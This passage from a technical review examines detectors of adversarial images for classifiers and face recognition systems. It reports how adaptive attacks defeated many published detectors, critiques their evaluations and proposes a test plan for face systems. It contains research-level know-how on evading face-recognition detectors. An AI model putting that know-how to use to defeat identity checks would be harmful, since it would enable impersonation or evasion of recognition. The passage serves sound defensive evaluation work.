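The two networks at the top of the table caught nearly every image from an attacker unaware of them, but an attacker who knew about them needed a perturbation only 10% to 13% larger than without them. The uncertainty score did best overall. On CIFAR-10, it raised the required perturbation about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change to the image was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only detector that they had not completely broken.

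Several detectors failed even against an attacker who was unaware of them. On CIFAR-10, the two top networks could catch 70% of adversarial images only by flagging 40% of natural ones. A detector that examined principal components in the classifier's inner layers caught 56% at the same false-positive rate. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of adversarial images scored as more natural than the originals. Another method compared whole sets of images using a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy. It could not distinguish 100 adversarial images from natural ones on MNIST, or even 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

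By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen that they selected from leading machine-learning conferences. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The thirteen included at least four detectors:

- *The Odds are Odd*, which checks how the scores respond to random noise;
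- *Temporal Dependency*, for speech recordings;
- *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, which trains a detector for each class;
- *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which checks how an image responds to noise and to further attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues include a table of the lessons from each defence. They list the need for a consistent loss for all four of these detectors, but for only one of the other nine defences. This suggests that poor losses are a particular problem in tests of detectors, where the attack has two goals. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defence needs its own attack.

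*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) applied the same two methods, alternating steps and orthogonal gradients, to four detectors that nobody had yet broken. One was a honeypot defence, which trains the classifier to respond strongly to a few planted patterns. Ordinary attacks find these patterns, and the detector recognises the resulting activity inside the network. Its AUROC against FGSM was 99.4%, and its designers had reported that an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 succeeded 2% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 5%, both new attacks succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. When the detector was allowed to flag half of all natural images, alternating steps succeeded 50.5% of the time and orthogonal gradients 93%.

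*A Few Large Shifts* lists whole-system accuracy for all four detectors and two newer ones on CIFAR-10 under the orthogonal attack, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Whole-system accuracy is 100% minus the undetected-success rate.

| Detector | ℓ∞ budget 0.01 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 (about 0.031) |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0% | 0% |
| Dense-layer analysis | 62.6% | 0% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 6.9% | 0% |
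| SPAM, which looks for hidden changes in the pixels | 1.2% | 0% |
| BEYOND, which compares an image with altered copies of itself | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| Layer inconsistency | 75.4% | 33.7% |

BEYOND performs better than layer inconsistency at the smaller budget but worse at the larger one, so the ranking of detectors can depend on the budget, as it can for classifiers.

Some detectors look for statistical differences between adversarial and natural images. Kaya and colleagues (2022) targeted these detectors with adversarial images that match the statistics of natural ones. Designers have since used similar attacks to test their own detectors.

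*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the repeated breaking of defences as a persistent cycle. It names adversarial training and randomised smoothing as defences that have withstood adaptive attacks. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the model's answer, but the guarantee typically doesn't cover all the changes a person would fail to notice. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on natural images.

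### Recent detectors

Four recent detectors come with adaptive results from their own designers:

- Layer inconsistency, from *A Few Large Shifts*, assumes that an adversarial perturbation grows sharply at a few layers of the classifier. One of its scores measures how well the outputs of earlier layers can be rebuilt from those of the last. The other measures how much the prediction changes under slight alterations to the image.
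- *USAD* tests a batch of images at once. It compares the batch with natural images in two ways: how widely the classifier's internal outputs are spread, and how they respond to random noise.
- Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, adapt a detector built for one classifier so that it works with another.
- Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low probability.

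These are the results for the most successful adaptive attack on each:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency | 5% | PGD with a weighted sum, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 79% of images fool the classifier undetected |
| USAD, batches of 10 | 5% of natural batches | PGD with a combined loss, budget 4/255 | 18% of adversarial batches go undetected |
| GraphRectify | Not reported | FGSM with a weighted sum, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | AUROC of 83.6% |
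| Signature-guided verifier | About 5% | Carlini–Wagner type, ℓ2 limit 3.0 | 96% of successful images go undetected |

The GraphRectify figure is an average over three datasets, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

#### Layer inconsistency

Layer inconsistency detected ordinary AutoAttack images with an AUROC of 99.99%. An adaptive attack that used a weighted sum cut the system's accuracy to about 21%, lower than the newer orthogonal-gradients method did. *A Few Large Shifts* tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a false-positive rate of 25%, the attack succeeded more often with each increase in the weight, so weights above 1 might have worked even better.

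The detector does create a conflict for the attacker. On 1,000 successful PGD images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering the rebuilding score pointed in largely opposite directions, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 is exactly opposite). At that angle, a step made orthogonal to the other gradient would keep about 65% of its original length.

When the classifier was also adversarially trained, the system's accuracy under the weighted attack was about 93%. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% hardly changed the result for a weight of 1, so the images that got past the detector must have scored well below the threshold. This can mean that the attack optimized against the detector more than it needed to. *A Few Large Shifts* leaves restarts and stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

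#### USAD

*USAD* used attacks that raise the classifier's loss while making the batch statistics look natural. With batches of ten images, the test based on spread alone detected every batch from ordinary PGD but only 18.6% of batches from an attack aimed at that test. The noise test's detection rate fell less, from 48.6% to 38.8%. Together, the two tests detected 81.8% of batches from an attack aimed at both, and at least 99.8% when batches had 20 or more images.

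The combined test may be harder to evade because the attacker has to match two statistics, or the combined loss may be harder to minimise. To find out, one could run the combined test on the images from the attacks on each statistic alone. If more of those batches passed than batches from the combined attack, the combined attack would be too weak.

The adaptive results also assume that every image in the batch is adversarial. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were natural, USAD caught only 35% of batches, even though the rest were attacked with ordinary PGD. An attacker who needs only one success could therefore hide an adversarial image among natural ones. Because USAD judges whole batches, its detection rates are also not comparable with those of detectors that judge each image.

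#### GraphRectify

GraphRectify had an average AUROC of 87.7% over four attacks that all weighted the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equally. Its AUROC was 83.6% for one-step FGSM, 87.4% for PGD with 20 steps, and 91.2% for an APGD-type attack with 100 steps. The attack with the most steps was the easiest to detect, although more steps should help an attacker.

The fixed weights may explain this. Cross-entropy can keep rising long after the classifier is wrong, so a longer search may push the image deeper into the wrong class while also making it easier to detect. The averages may also include failed attempts, which would affect FGSM most. Vashagh and Razavi-Far could have tested these explanations by trying other weights and counting only the images that fooled the classifier.

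#### Signature-guided verification

The verifier learns from images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier to detect. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) had already described this kind of training as a game in which the attacker adjusts the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector to lower it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far added activation signatures, patterns of internal activity typical of natural images in each class. During training, the attacker tries to make the images match the signature of the wrong class so that they are harder to detect.

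On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 57% of successful PGD images got past the verifier. The results were almost the same for APGD images and for AutoAttack images that the testers had refined to evade the verifier, although neither attack was used in training. Four simpler detectors did far worse, missing 98% to 100% of images from attacks aimed at them.

This improvement came from training on adaptive attacks, not from the signatures. In a single comparison on CIFAR-10, removing that training lowered the AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0%. The variant without signatures had a higher adaptive AUROC than the variant with them, at 83.2% against 79.1% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and 85.5% against 80.5% on SVHN. The signatures mainly helped the verifier classify natural images correctly.

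The protection did not carry over well to ℓ2 attacks. About 95% of successful images from a Carlini–Wagner-type attack went undetected on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Perturbation size may explain much of this difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, but the ℓ2 attack could go up to 3.0. For STL-10 images at their full size of 96 by 96 pixels, the corresponding maximum is 5.2, so the ℓ2 attack would have had the tighter limit. Measuring the smallest undetected ℓ2 perturbation for each image, with and without the verifier, would show how much protection remains below 3.0.

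## Testing detectors for face recognition

A face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data, so its network turns each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes as an ordinary classifier does. Training makes these vectors similar for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar for different people. The system stores a vector for each person it should recognize and compares the vectors of new faces with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

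Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish verification from identification. Verification compares two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. Identification looks for a person among many stored identities. A verification system accepts two faces as a match if their similarity is above a threshold. It can wrongly accept a stranger (a false accept) or reject the right person (a false reject).

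Some attackers want to avoid recognition. For example, a person applying for a second driving licence under a new name needs to avoid matching the photograph on the first one. Others want to impersonate someone, such as the owner of a phone they have stolen.

Kilany and Mahfouz also distinguish adversarial perturbations from two other threats. In a spoofing attack, someone holds a printed photograph or a video up to the camera, or wears a mask. In digital manipulation, which includes deepfakes, a generative model visibly changes a face, for example by swapping it for another person's. An adversarial perturbation leaves the face looking the same to a human, and the attacker usually needs a way to submit an image file. Some attacks fall between these categories, such as glasses with a computed pattern printed on the frame. A detection rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the rates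 for the others, so a tester should report each rate separately.

### How the similarity threshold changes the smallest perturbation

In verification, the classifier's decision boundary gives way to the similarity threshold. Let s(x) be the similarity between photograph x and a stored vector, and let T be the threshold. The minimal-norm problem then has two versions:

- Avoiding recognition: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to s(x + δ) < T, where the stored vector is the person's own.
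- Impersonation: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to s(x + δ) > T, where the stored vector is the target's.

In both versions, pixels must stay in their valid range. If f(x) is s(x) − T in the first version and T − s(x) in the second, the attack succeeds when f(x) drops below zero, as with a classifier, so attacks such as FMN need few changes to search for these perturbations.

The answer depends on T. Suppose a photograph's vector is 30° from its owner's stored vector and 90° from the target's, and a perturbation of size 1 can turn it by 10° in any direction. These are the smallest perturbations at three thresholds:

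| Threshold | Angle at the threshold | Avoiding recognition | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 1.6 | 4.4 |

A stricter threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition and harder to impersonate someone. If a detector catches only large perturbations, raising the threshold T from 0.3 to 0.7 will therefore make the same detector score better against impersonation and worse against avoidance.

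The appendix of *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect. It reports attacks on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, at two thresholds, which allowed false accepts in 1% and 0.1% of comparisons. With a budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, BIM succeeded on 29.5% of faces at the looser threshold and 38.1% at the stricter one. We would expect this increase if the attack was trying to avoid recognition.

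Identification is closer to ordinary classification. To make the system return a wrong name, the attacker has to make the face more similar to some other enrolled person than to the right one. Each newly enrolled person is another possible wrong answer, so enrolling more people can shrink the smallest successful perturbation but never enlarge it. If the system also answers "unknown" when the similarity is below a threshold, the tester has to decide whether "unknown" counts as a successful attack, as it would for an attacker on a watch list.

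In face recognition, one run of a minimal-norm attack covers every budget at a single similarity threshold. A fixed-budget run can cover every threshold at its budget if it pushes the similarity as far as it can, because the final similarity shows which thresholds it has crossed.

### From classifier attacks to feature attacks

An attack designed for a classifier may not work on a system that compares feature vectors. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* covers attacks on both types of system and examines whether a detector trained on attacks against classifiers can catch attacks against systems that compare feature vectors.

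The experiments used photographs of 500 people from VGGFace2, a large collection of celebrity faces. The recognition network has 16 blocks of layers. The detector takes the network's output after each block and measures its distance to a typical output for each of the 500 people, which gives 16 × 500 = 8,000 numbers. A small neural network then uses these numbers to label the image natural or adversarial. The detector had eight versions, which differed in the type of network, the distance measure and how the typical output was chosen.

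For the training attacks, the researchers added a final layer that turned the network into a classifier of the 500 people. They attacked it with BIM, MI-FGSM and the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, aiming for either a chosen wrong identity (targeted) or any wrong identity (untargeted).

The test attack altered one person's photograph to make its feature vector resemble a second person's, changing no pixel by more than 5, 7 or 10 levels. It stopped as soon as a search for the nearest stored vector returned the second person or, in the untargeted version, anyone but the right person. It succeeded at least 95.6% of the time.

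The table gives the range of AUROCs. The first three rows cover all eight versions of the detector, and the last covers the four best versions at each of the three budgets.

| Attack | Used in training | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Yes | 86.8–98.6% | 73.0–92.9% |
| MI-FGSM | Yes | 91.5–99.1% | 73.9–93.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 66.8–90.4% | 46.0–61.5% |
| Feature attack | No | 90.8–98.0% | 46.7–70.0% |

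The paper concludes that the detectors generalise to attacks they had never seen, and mentions the idea of a "universal" detector. Only the targeted results support this conclusion, since several of the untargeted results are close to guessing. The version with the highest AUROC on targeted feature attacks (98.0%) had the lowest on untargeted ones (46.7%), so a designer who looked only at targeted attacks would have picked the worst detector for untargeted ones.

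According to the paper, this is because untargeted attacks tend to stop at the closest wrong answer, which leaves little for a distance-based detector to detect. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack is also designed to keep the perturbation small, and it was the hardest to detect even though the detectors had trained on it.

The second half of the paper tests the same images on verification, with a similarity threshold of 0.448. The table shows the share of wrong decisions before and after each attack, using the 5-level budget for the feature attack:

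| Attack | Different people accepted, before and after | Same person rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attack, targeted | 4.0%, 92.8% | 5.4%, 18.9% |
| Feature attack, untargeted | 19.9%, 81.5% | 4.1%, 9.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 50.5%, 34.9% | 4.0%, 17.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 8.0%, 9.3% | 4.0%, 6.2% |

Most Carlini–Wagner images fooled the classifier without fooling verification, so detection rates on such images are a poor measure of a verification system's security. (It is hard to explain why the system accepted half of the pairs of different people before the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, when it should have accepted only a few percent.) The untargeted feature attack is more worrying because the system matched the altered face to the wrong person 81.5% of the time, and these images were hard to detect. An attacker who does not care whom they match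 could use it.

The feature attack also rarely made the system reject the right person. An image can match a second person while still matching its owner, so an attack can succeed at one goal and fail at the other.

The only minimal-norm attack targeted the classifier, so the paper doesn't show how the detector would handle the smallest perturbation that crosses the similarity threshold. The detector measures distances to the same 500 people in training and testing. Enrolling one more person would add 16 numbers to its input, so the detector would need retraining.

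### AmI and the effect of repeated attempts

AmI is based on the idea that a network should recognise a face by its eyes, nose and mouth. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) first looked for the units inside the network that respond to these features. For example, they counted a unit as a nose unit only if it changed when they pasted other people's noses onto a face and stayed the same when they pasted the original nose onto other faces. Ten photographs were enough for this step.

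AmI then runs the network twice on each new image, once normally and once with the feature units strengthened and many of the others weakened. It flags the image if the two runs produce different identities. It needs no adversarial examples for training. Tao and colleagues tested it on VGG-Face, which they used as a classifier, so their results don't cover systems that match faces using a similarity threshold.

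In the reported tests, AmI caught an average of 94% of adversarial images over seven attacks, with a false-positive rate of 9.9%. Feature squeezing caught 55%, with a false-positive rate of 23.3%. On the Carlini–Wagner attack, AmI caught 99% of the ℓ2 images and 97% to 100% of the ℓ∞ images.

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) found that AmI, a detector for face recognition, is not robust. The attack picks a wrong identity at random, makes an image that the ordinary network assigns to that identity with high confidence, and checks whether AmI flags it. If it does, the attack tries another identity. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, without changing any pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range.

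The two results are compatible. If AmI catches each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, a median of 25 attempts means p²⁵ is about one half, so p is about 97%. That is close to what Tao and colleagues reported for this type of attack. They counted single attempts, while Carlini counted faces for which at least one attempt got through. Carlini's measure is the right one for an attacker who has a copy of the system and can test images in private. An attacker without a copy would typically set off about two dozen alarms before succeeding.

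The attack makes its images without using AmI, but it uses AmI's detection results to choose which image to keep. The attacker therefore needs access to AmI as well as the classifier, although Carlini calls the attack unaware of the defence. Carlini expected an attack designed to evade AmI to need far fewer attempts.

Later work also raised doubts about the original detection rates. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran the published code with its default settings and caught only 19% and 40% of images in two patch attacks, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. For FGSM they got 66% instead of 91%. They could match the published rates only by lowering a setting called β from its default of 60 to a different value for each attack, between 8 and 19. Tuning the detector to each attack means it is not being tested on unseen attacks.

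The setting controls how much AmI strengthens the feature units. It multiplies a unit's output v by

1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the feature units' outputs. For a unit three standard deviations above the minimum, the factor is 1.20 with β = 60 and 1.60 with β = 5. A lower β therefore distorts the network more, and the second run disagrees with the first more often for any image, natural or not.

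In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) argued that AmI withstands Carlini's attack with β = 5, because it then flagged all four images that had passed with β = 60. But the attacker had selected those images to pass at β = 60 and could repeat the selection at β = 5. In Ma and Ye's later results, AmI with β = 5 also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 attacked images (92%) that had *not* fooled the network. These images were not untouched photographs, but a detector that flags nearly all failed attacks probably flags many natural faces as well.

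Their counts should be treated with some caution. In the run with β = 60, 13 of 4,264 images fooled the original network, compared with 1,320 of 6,705 in the run with β = 5. Changing β does not affect the original network, so something else must have differed between the runs.

### Training on artificial noise

Another way to prepare for unseen attacks is to train a detector on made-up noise. Wang, Xian and colleagues took real faces, added noise to half of them, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. They used three patterns:

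- independent random changes to each pixel, to imitate attacks such as FGSM;
- random changes to small blocks of pixels, to imitate attacks that smooth their perturbations;
- faint patches of colour around the eyes, nose and mouth, to imitate attacks that use a generative network.

The detector divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and bases its decision on the most suspicious cell, since an attack may alter only a small part of the face. It doesn't use the recognition network, so an operator can put it in front of any recognition system.

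Wang and colleagues tested this self-perturbation detector on eight gradient-based attacks and two generator-based ones, Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN. On LFW, a standard set of face photographs, the AUROC was at least 99.7% for all eight gradient-based attacks. On CelebA-HQ, which has sharper and more varied images, the AUROC was 91.7% to 99.7% for the gradient-based attacks and 96.6% and 89.7% for the two generator-based ones. Two detectors designed for deepfakes and similar forgeries had lower AUROCs on the generator-based attacks, between 52.5% and 88.2%, which is another reason to treat deepfakes and adversarial faces as separate problems.

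How well the detector catches an attack seems to depend on how closely the made-up noise resembles that attack. A detector trained only on the pixel noise had an AUROC of 99.6% on FGSM and 64.5% on TIM, an attack that smooths its perturbations. When trained only on the block noise, its AUROC was 81.4% on FGSM and 98.9% on TIM. The detector had not seen any of the ten attacks in training, but its designers had chosen the noise patterns after studying both families of attack. An attack with a fourth kind of pattern would be a harder test.

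None of the ten attacks is minimal-norm. The gradient-based ones all used a budget of 5 levels, and most of the resulting images may not have fooled the recognition system. The appendix gives success rates against ArcFace for seven of these attacks at this budget, and none exceeded 1.8%. The images in the main test came from runs with smaller steps. Wang and colleagues give no success rate for those runs, though they expected only a slight improvement. They chose the small budget to make detection difficult, but attacks that fail do not threaten the operator.

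It would be wrong to conclude from these success rates that small perturbations can't defeat ArcFace. The attacks took steps of 5 levels, as large as the whole budget, and a minimal-norm search might find much smaller perturbations for some faces. Another of their experiments suggests what could happen then. They trained a plain network on FGSM faces with one budget and tested it on others:

| Training budget | Caught at 5 levels | At 3 levels | At 2 levels | At 1 level |
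|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels | 99.7% | 54.3% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| 3 levels | 100% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 26.6% |

The finished detector might do better, since its made-up noise includes weaker changes, but Wang and colleagues did not report this test for it. They found that a detector trained on LFW failed on adversarial faces from CelebA-HQ, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on images from an operator's own cameras.

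### Perturbation Forgery and its covering argument

Some of the same researchers tried to put this approach on a firmer footing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, a paper that appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, start from the noise of one real attack, usually FGSM. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 1,000 FGSM perturbations and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
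2. For each batch of training images, shift the distribution's mean and covariance at random and draw new noise from it.
3. Keep the noise only in areas with sharp detail that also stand out or influence the classifier.
4. Add it to half of the natural images in the batch, and train a detector to tell the halves apart.

The argument for this method is based on modelling the noise of every attack as a Gaussian distribution. The distributions of attacks with the same norm and budget lie within some distance of each other, so a large enough ball around the FGSM distribution contains them all. If the randomly shifted distributions fill the ball, they "cover" all of these attacks, and a detector trained on them should recognise attacks it has never seen.

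The theorem relies heavily on the Gaussian assumption. It describes an attack's noise by the mean for each pixel and a single variance, so it treats independent changes to each pixel the same as changes to whole blocks with the same mean and variance. In the earlier paper, detectors trained on one of these patterns did poorly on attacks that resembled the other. The method fits a full covariance, which can represent block changes, but the theorem doesn't show that random shifts will produce them.

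An untouched photograph has a perturbation of zero, so a covering that includes attacks of every size must include images very close to natural ones. No detector can reliably tell those images from natural ones, and minimal-norm attacks are the most likely to produce them. The evidence for the detector therefore has to come from its test results.

Those results are strong for fixed-budget attacks. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4 levels, the AUROC was between 98.6% and 99.4% for eight attacks. These attacks included AutoAttack and the "minimum-margin attack", which used the same fixed budget as the others despite its name. For five attacks based on generative models, the AUROC was between 92.2% and 98.8%.

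For faces, the paper compares the new detector with the self-perturbation one:

| Attack | Type | Self-perturbation | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPIM | Gradient-based | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| Adv-Makeup | Generator-based | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| AMT-GAN | Generator-based | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial sticker | Physical | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Adversarial glasses | Physical | 92.4% | Over 99.9% |
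| Adversarial mask | Physical | 98.6% | Over 99.9% |

The self-perturbation detector's AUROC on TIPIM is 92.6%, well below the 100% reported in its own paper, although both tests used LFW. The budgets were 4 and 5 levels respectively, so the gap could be another sign that the detector weakens as perturbations shrink, or the two teams may have trained it differently. The near-perfect results on stickers, glasses and masks are hard to interpret because a detector that flags any sticker or pair of glasses would score just as well. As a control, the natural images should include people wearing ordinary stickers and glasses.

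Only one of the six face attacks adds a faint gradient-based perturbation, and none searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The results therefore don't show whether Perturbation Forgery would detect a minimal-norm attack on face similarity.

The white-box test, in which the attacker knows the detector, used CIFAR-10 rather than face images. Five attacks used a weighted sum with equal weights, and the detector's AUROC was between 90.2% and 91.8%. Better-chosen weights might have lowered it. The paper doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded undetected.

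### The 2025 challenge and the current state of testing

Most of these results come from the detectors' own designers. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome of an independent test at that year's International Joint Conference on Biometrics. Teams received faces altered by ten attacks and had to detect altered faces in a private test set. The organisers computed the attacks on ArcFace, which stood in for a system whose details the attacker doesn't know.

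| Entry | Altered faces missed | Natural faces flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.5% | 99.95% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 17.0% | 99.92% |
| Team-Roma | 8.7% | 0.43% | 98.88% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.2% | 99.67% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 46.61% |

The winning detector is a small network trained to identify which of the ten attacks altered an image. It adds up its scores for all ten attacks to decide whether the image is adversarial.

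BioLab's second entry shows how much the threshold matters. It had an AUROC of 99.92%, but at the threshold the team submitted, it flagged one natural face in six. With an AUROC that high, some other threshold must have given far fewer false alarms while still catching nearly all the attacks. The private test used high-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications, while the training photographs came from LFW and a celebrity collection. This difference could have shifted the detector's scores.

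The challenge used minimal-norm attacks only in training, where the ten attacks included DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS. One of the four test attacks, PI-FGSM, was also in the training set. The three new ones were SI-FGSM, a grid of black lines over the face, and a change to the most significant bits of the pixel values. The last two are easy to see. The grid was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 77.3% for Team-Roma and over 93% for BioLab and Polish Samurai.

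Teams in the detection track also had to determine only whether someone had altered an image, not whether the alteration worked. A parallel track measured how often the attacks fooled the teams' recognition systems. SI-FGSM succeeded against the best system in 14% of attempts to avoid recognition and 6% of attempts at impersonation, so many of the altered faces the detectors caught would probably have been harmless.

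The survey by Kilany and Mahfouz suggests that this pattern is common. It lists five detectors tested on faces and the attacks used in each test. Three of the tests included a minimal-norm attack (DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner or EAD). The survey lists no tests with DDN, FMN or any other newer attack. It also describes newer threats, such as patterns projected onto a real face and attacks that use many varied stand-in models to fool an unknown system.

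### A test plan for a face system

A test of a detector for face recognition should hold out people, attacks and recognition models, and repeat the scoring at several similarity thresholds.

1. **Divide the people, then the photographs.** Use one group of people to train the detector, another to set thresholds and a third for the test. The test group should include photographs from a second source, such as a different camera. Enrol each test person with one photograph and attack another.

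2. **Choose the similarity thresholds.** Set them for false-accept rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, or whatever the operator uses. The lowest rate needs many comparisons. With two photographs each of 1,000 people, comparing everyone's first photograph with everyone else's second gives 999,000 pairs, of which about ten would be false accepts at 0.001%.

3. **Set the detector's threshold on natural faces.** Its false alarms add to the system's own mistakes. If the system rejects 1% of genuine users and the detector flags 5%, up to 6% of genuine users will have trouble getting in.

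4. **Run both goals with several attacks.** For avoidance and for impersonation, use a fixed-budget attack on the similarity at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and a minimal-norm attack such as FMN at each similarity threshold. Add a generator-based attack. If the detector trained on any attacks, leave their whole family out of the unseen-attack score. For impersonation, include both random targets and the most similar-looking person in the test group, because the second kind should need smaller perturbations.

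5. **Change the recognition model.** Compute the attacks once on the model that the system uses and once on a different one. If the detector reads the recognition model's internal outputs, also install it on a model that had no part in its design, and repeat the test there.

6. **Keep only the attacks that work on the whole system.** Run each saved photograph through face detection, alignment and resizing before comparing vectors, because these steps can undo a slight perturbation just as rounding can.

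7. **Attack the detector as well.** Search for the smallest undetected perturbation at each similarity threshold.

8. **Test physical attacks and deepfakes separately.** Use natural photographs of people with ordinary glasses, make-up and masks as the comparison.

For each goal and similarity threshold, the tester should report the undetected-success rate and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, with and without the detector.

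## Judging whether a reported result is believable

Most readers of a detector paper can't design their own attack, but they can compare the claimed result with the best results for robust classifiers in a few minutes. If they have the code, they can also test whether the attack used to evaluate the detector works.

### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is ignored, detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly.

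The theorem concerns a classifier with a detector attached, so that the system either accepts an image and names a class or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on a natural image x if

- it accepts x and names the correct class, y;
- it rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x.

Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image z, the new classifier does the following:

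1. Run the system on z. If the system accepts z, return the class it names.
2. If the system rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the class it names for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the system is robust at ε on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get z. If the system accepts z, it must label it y, because z is within ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search in step 2 must find an accepted input, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z.

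The search may find some other accepted image, w, before it finds x. This is where the proof needs the triangle inequality, which says that going from x to w directly is never longer than going through z:

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So w is also within ε of x. The system accepted w, so it must have classified it as y. The new classifier therefore classifies z correctly in every case, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's at ε.

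Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes "no" as 000 and "yes" as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

### What the slowness does to the conclusion

Step 2 can be too slow to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, it can take up to nine values, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A gradient search would be much faster, but with a neural network it might miss the accepted images.

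The theorem therefore doesn't refute a strong detection claim, because the detector could be as good as its designers say while the matching classifier is too slow to run. Tramèr argues that such a claim should still surprise us, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. The slow classifier needs no training data beyond the detector's, and it spends its extra time only when it makes a prediction. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by data, since adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does far worse on new ones. The argument is not conclusive, because robust classification does require impractical amounts of computation for some artificial problems.

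More computation during training improves robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 300 million synthetic images and raised the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy at 8/255 from 71% to 74%. They estimated that matching humans would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics cards.

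A detection claim that implies a far better classifier than any known one is much more likely to be wrong than to be an unannounced breakthrough. The detector's designers can sometimes check by building the implied classifier and attacking it. The classifier is fast enough for this if a gradient search reliably finds accepted images near the rejected ones.

### Comparing a claim with the best classifier

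Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy with a detector on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. The best robust accuracy Tramèr found at 4/255 was about 79%, so the paper's claim would imply a gain of about 11 percentage points.

The record has risen since then. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Bartoldson and colleagues' model ranked first, with an accuracy of 93.68% on natural images and 73.71% at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reports that it was still first. RobustBench gives no figure for 4/255, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that most papers test only at 8/255.

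We can still estimate the accuracy at 4/255. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so it must lie between 73.7% and 93.7%, with a midpoint of about 84%. The 79% in Tramèr's comparison was probably slightly above the midpoint for that older model, so 85% is a reasonable guess for the new one. Running a good minimal-norm attack once would provide a measured value.

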